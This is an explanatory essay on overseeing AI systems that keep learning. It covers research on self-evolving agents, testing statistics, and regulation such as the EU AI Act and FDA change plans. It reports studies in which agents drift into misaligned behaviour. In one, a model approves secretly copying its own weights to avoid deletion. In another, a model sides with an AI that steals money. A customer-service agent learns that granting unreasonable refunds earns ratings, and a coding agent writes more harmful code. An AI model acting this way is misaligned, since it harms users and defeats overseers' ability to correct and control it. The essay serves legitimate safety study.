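An agent can also change without any training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through their own experience. One was a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed. It worked through a standard set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had learned. With these summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

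The researchers also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was clearly the cause of the drop, but its exact size is uncertain because the test used only ten questions every ten rounds.

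Models that changed their weights declined more gradually. Shao and colleagues trained two models with seven billion weights on programming tasks the models had set themselves, and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps. Their answers to harmful requests became steadily less safe, although none of the tasks were about anything harmful. Regular tests suit a gradual decline like this. When a model learns by keeping notes, a single bad lesson can take effect at once, so it makes more sense to check each important change to the notes.

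*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three other ways notes can go wrong. Facts can change a little each time an agent summarises its own summaries, an agent can turn a clumsy workaround into a habit, and accumulated biases can lead it to depart from its instructions. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for such problems, cites evidence that agents imitate their own past mistakes and so reinforce them. Keeping the original records helps with the errors from repeated summarising, because an overseer can compare the current notes with what happened.

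Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the programming agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, it refused 66.9% of the harmful requests, still far below the original 99.4%.

### What one new fact can do

A model might also change its behaviour because it has learned something that seems true. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) tested this with an invented 2027 report in which a respected research consortium concludes that the most advanced language models are moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents that mentioned the report or its consequences and trained Qwen3-32B on them three times over. The model then mostly answered questions as if the report were real.

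Juggins asked the trained model about an AI that had stolen money from its user because the AI felt exploited. The trained model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original model almost never did. Putting a summary of the report in the original model's context had an even larger effect, so freezing the weights would not have prevented the change.

In longer conversations, the effect depended on the subject. An automated auditor put the trained model through seven scenarios, five times each. In the one about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, and in one run it approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, some of which involved shutting down or deleting an AI, it behaved much like the original. The seventh result was hard to interpret because the training had damaged the model's ability to use tools. The evidence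 is limited to one model, one fact and a few runs, but without the welfare scenario, the tests would have shown almost no change.

In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on political conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topics, but still changed results on a separate test of gender bias. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that repeated false statements in continued training replaced a model's factual beliefs while measures of its alignment stayed largely stable. An overseer who tracked only those measures would have missed the change.

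### What overseers can inspect and undo

Where and when a system learns determines what people can check. The table compares three arrangements.

| Where the system learns | What overseers can read | When they can test | How they can undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Every note | Before or after each change to the notes | Delete or restore the note |
| Weights, in separate versions | Training data and test results | Before each release | Restore the previous checkpoint |
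| Weights, continuously | Logs of what the model learned from | On a frozen copy, while the live model keeps changing | Restore an older copy and lose everything learned since |

Notes are the easiest to oversee, but people can read one and miss the danger. "Customers who receive refunds give high ratings" is a reasonable observation, but it ruined the customer-service agent. So overseers have to read an agent's notes and also test how it behaves when it uses them.

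An offline phase gives overseers a natural point to test the new weights, compare them with the old ones and decide whether to release them. A company may want such a phase for this reason even if the model could learn well without one. Cursor's five-hour cycle had such a point without interrupting the service.

Overseers can test a copy of a continuously learning model, but the results will always be somewhat out of date. If the tests take five hours and the weights change every minute, the live model is 300 updates ahead by the time the results arrive. A company could solve this by letting the model learn continuously on separate hardware and releasing only tested copies, though users would wait longer to benefit from what it learned. A check between learning and release matters most for safety, and an offline phase is one way to provide it.

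Several proposals would make the gate less necessary. Barez suggests setting limits on how far a model may move from its tested state, and retesting it if it goes beyond them. The KL divergence could measure this movement, since it predicted forgetting well in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. But it is an average, so it can hide a large change on a rare subject, as in the welfare scenario. Barez also proposes separating the parts of a model that keep it safe from the parts that learn, and checking directly whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal still exist after an update. The tools for this are immature, because most methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model stays the same.

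Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as what it is like at release. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories with different users, some of them malicious. They would suspend learning at regular intervals to test each copy. They could then train a second system to predict from a copy's current state how its behaviour will change, and pause or reverse learning when the predicted behaviour is bad or the predictions become unreliable.

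This may not work if the system is chaotic, because tiny differences then grow so quickly that long-range prediction is impossible, as with the weather. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so even if every simulation ends in a good one, the real system could still end in a bad one. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat both possibilities as questions for experiments, and suggest that developers choose learning methods whose results are easier to predict.

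### How many tests a changing model needs

A company that releases a version every five hours releases 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 versions a year. Suppose it wants to notice if an update raises the rate of some failure from 1% to 2%. The number of test prompts needed for each version is

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size, at the usual 5% significance level. The answer is about 2,300 prompts per version, or 4 million a year. At one cent per prompt, that would cost about $40,000. If each test is a long agent task that costs $5, it would cost $20 million. Both prices are invented, but the gap between simple questions and agent tasks is real, and so is the problem of time. A 12-hour test like those in EdgeBench can't finish within a five-hour cycle.

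These figures are for one kind of failure and allow for many mistakes. At the 5% level, about 44 harmless updates a year would look worse by chance. Cutting that to one false alarm a year takes about 4,900 prompts per version. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a model passes all 2,300 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or 1,300 failures in a million conversations.

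Gradual decline is a different problem. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90% of a set of difficult requests, and each version is 0.1 percentage points worse than the last.

| Version | Safe answers (%) | Change from the previous version (points) | Change from the original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | | |
| 1 | 89.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 26 | 87.4 | −0.1 | −2.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | −0.1 | −20.0 |

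The company would need about 1.4 million prompts for each version to detect a drop of 0.1 points between neighbouring versions. A rule that allows each version to be slightly worse than the last could therefore let the model lose 20 points in 200 versions, or about six weeks, without raising an alarm. If the company also compares each version with the original, 2,300 prompts are enough to detect the decline by about the 26th version, in less than six days.

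A fixed reference also saves work. Once the company has tested the original model very thoroughly, it needs only about 1,000 prompts per version to notice a rise from 1% to 2%. It should keep the original model as well as its scores, so that it can run the model again whenever the judge or the questions change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers.

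The test questions will have to change, because a model can adapt to tests it is given repeatedly. Chan warns that this is especially likely if the results feed back into what the model learns. Even if they don't, a company that releases only versions that pass will gradually select for passing. The right answer can also change, and in those cases Chan suggests testing for consistency. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws in 2030 differ from those in 2025.

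A company could run quick tests on every version and thorough ones once a week, which means 52 thorough rounds a year instead of 1,752. A fault that only the thorough tests can find would then be in use for three and a half days on average before the next round begins.

Personal models would produce too many versions for this approach. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model, updated every minute. That makes 263 million versions a year, and testing each with 2,300 prompts would take about 600 billion prompts. Overseers would have to test a sample of the models and rely on automatic monitors that use little compute for the rest. Chan mentions monitors that read a model's internal activity and can perform as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute, but nobody had yet applied them to models that keep learning.

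### Rules for systems that keep learning

Some laws already allow for products that change. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to pass an assessment before it goes on the market and another after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems.

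The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, based on a law from December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's final guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, including automatic ones, without a new application. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

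Both systems approve a range of changes in advance, so they could in principle cover 1,752 updates a year. Advance approval works well for a device that detects tumours in scans, because everyone agrees on what it should do and how to measure it. A general-purpose model is much harder to cover, because its developer can't list in advance what users will teach it, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments show that a change in one area can affect others that are not in the plan.

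General-purpose models come under a different part of the AI Act. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, published in July 2025, commits companies to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think the earlier conclusions no longer hold. At Cursor's pace, a company would release 876 versions in six months, so effective monitoring depends almost entirely on the commitment to update sooner. A company will only know when that commitment applies if it tests its models between reports.

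*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies two further legal problems. The AI Act and a California law, SB 53, both decide which models need the strictest rules by how much computing power was used to train them. This test becomes less reliable if a model can gain dangerous abilities in use. Some commentators would regulate AI companies instead of individual models, but this also works less well if important changes happen after a model leaves the company.

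The other problem is liability. Suppose a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software firm adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent probably couldn't have recognised the change they caused, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Detailed logs of what the model learned, which Barez recommends, would at least show when the change happened. But the logs could also expose users' private conversations, and Wilf-Townsend expects continuous monitoring of individual models to raise the same concern.

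AI companies' safety frameworks set conditions for new tests, but these conditions suit large, occasional changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The version that took effect in February 2026 provides for risk reports on its models every three to six months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, and smaller updates that unexpectedly increase a model's abilities.

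A model that changes slightly every few hours might never set off a trigger of this kind. Anthropic's six-month rule handled this better because it added small improvements together. But all of these triggers mainly concern dangerous abilities, and a model can become less willing to refuse without becoming more capable. A trigger for models that keep changing would also need to count behavioural drift from a fixed reference.

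### Faster fixes

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists risks, but also argues that continual updates could make models safer because developers could correct faults sooner. If an agent misbehaves in an unforeseen situation, its developer could retrain it within hours, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. The post also suggests a small amount of training in good character before each daily release. Readable memories would give monitors more to inspect, and an agent that remembered what it had done could explain its actions better, if it was honest.

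Cursor's experience supports the basic idea, since its engineers found and fixed two faults in the reward while the model was in use. Whether fast updates reduce harm overall depends on a simple product:

time with a fault per year = faults per year × time until each is fixed

Suppose one in 100 five-hourly updates introduces a serious fault that the tests miss, and it takes two days to notice and five hours to fix. The model then spends about 39 days a year with a fault. Suppose another company releases a version every six weeks, one in ten has such a fault, and the next version fixes it. That comes to about 37 days. The two are nearly equal, but if the first company can notice faults within five hours, its total falls to about a week. Most of the advantage of fast updates therefore comes from good monitoring. (The second company could also improve its figure by going back to the previous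 version.)

All of this assumes that retraining removes the fault. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a model that had trained itself was then given extra safety training, which raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before it trained itself. Restoring an old checkpoint is more reliable, but it discards anything useful the model has learned since.
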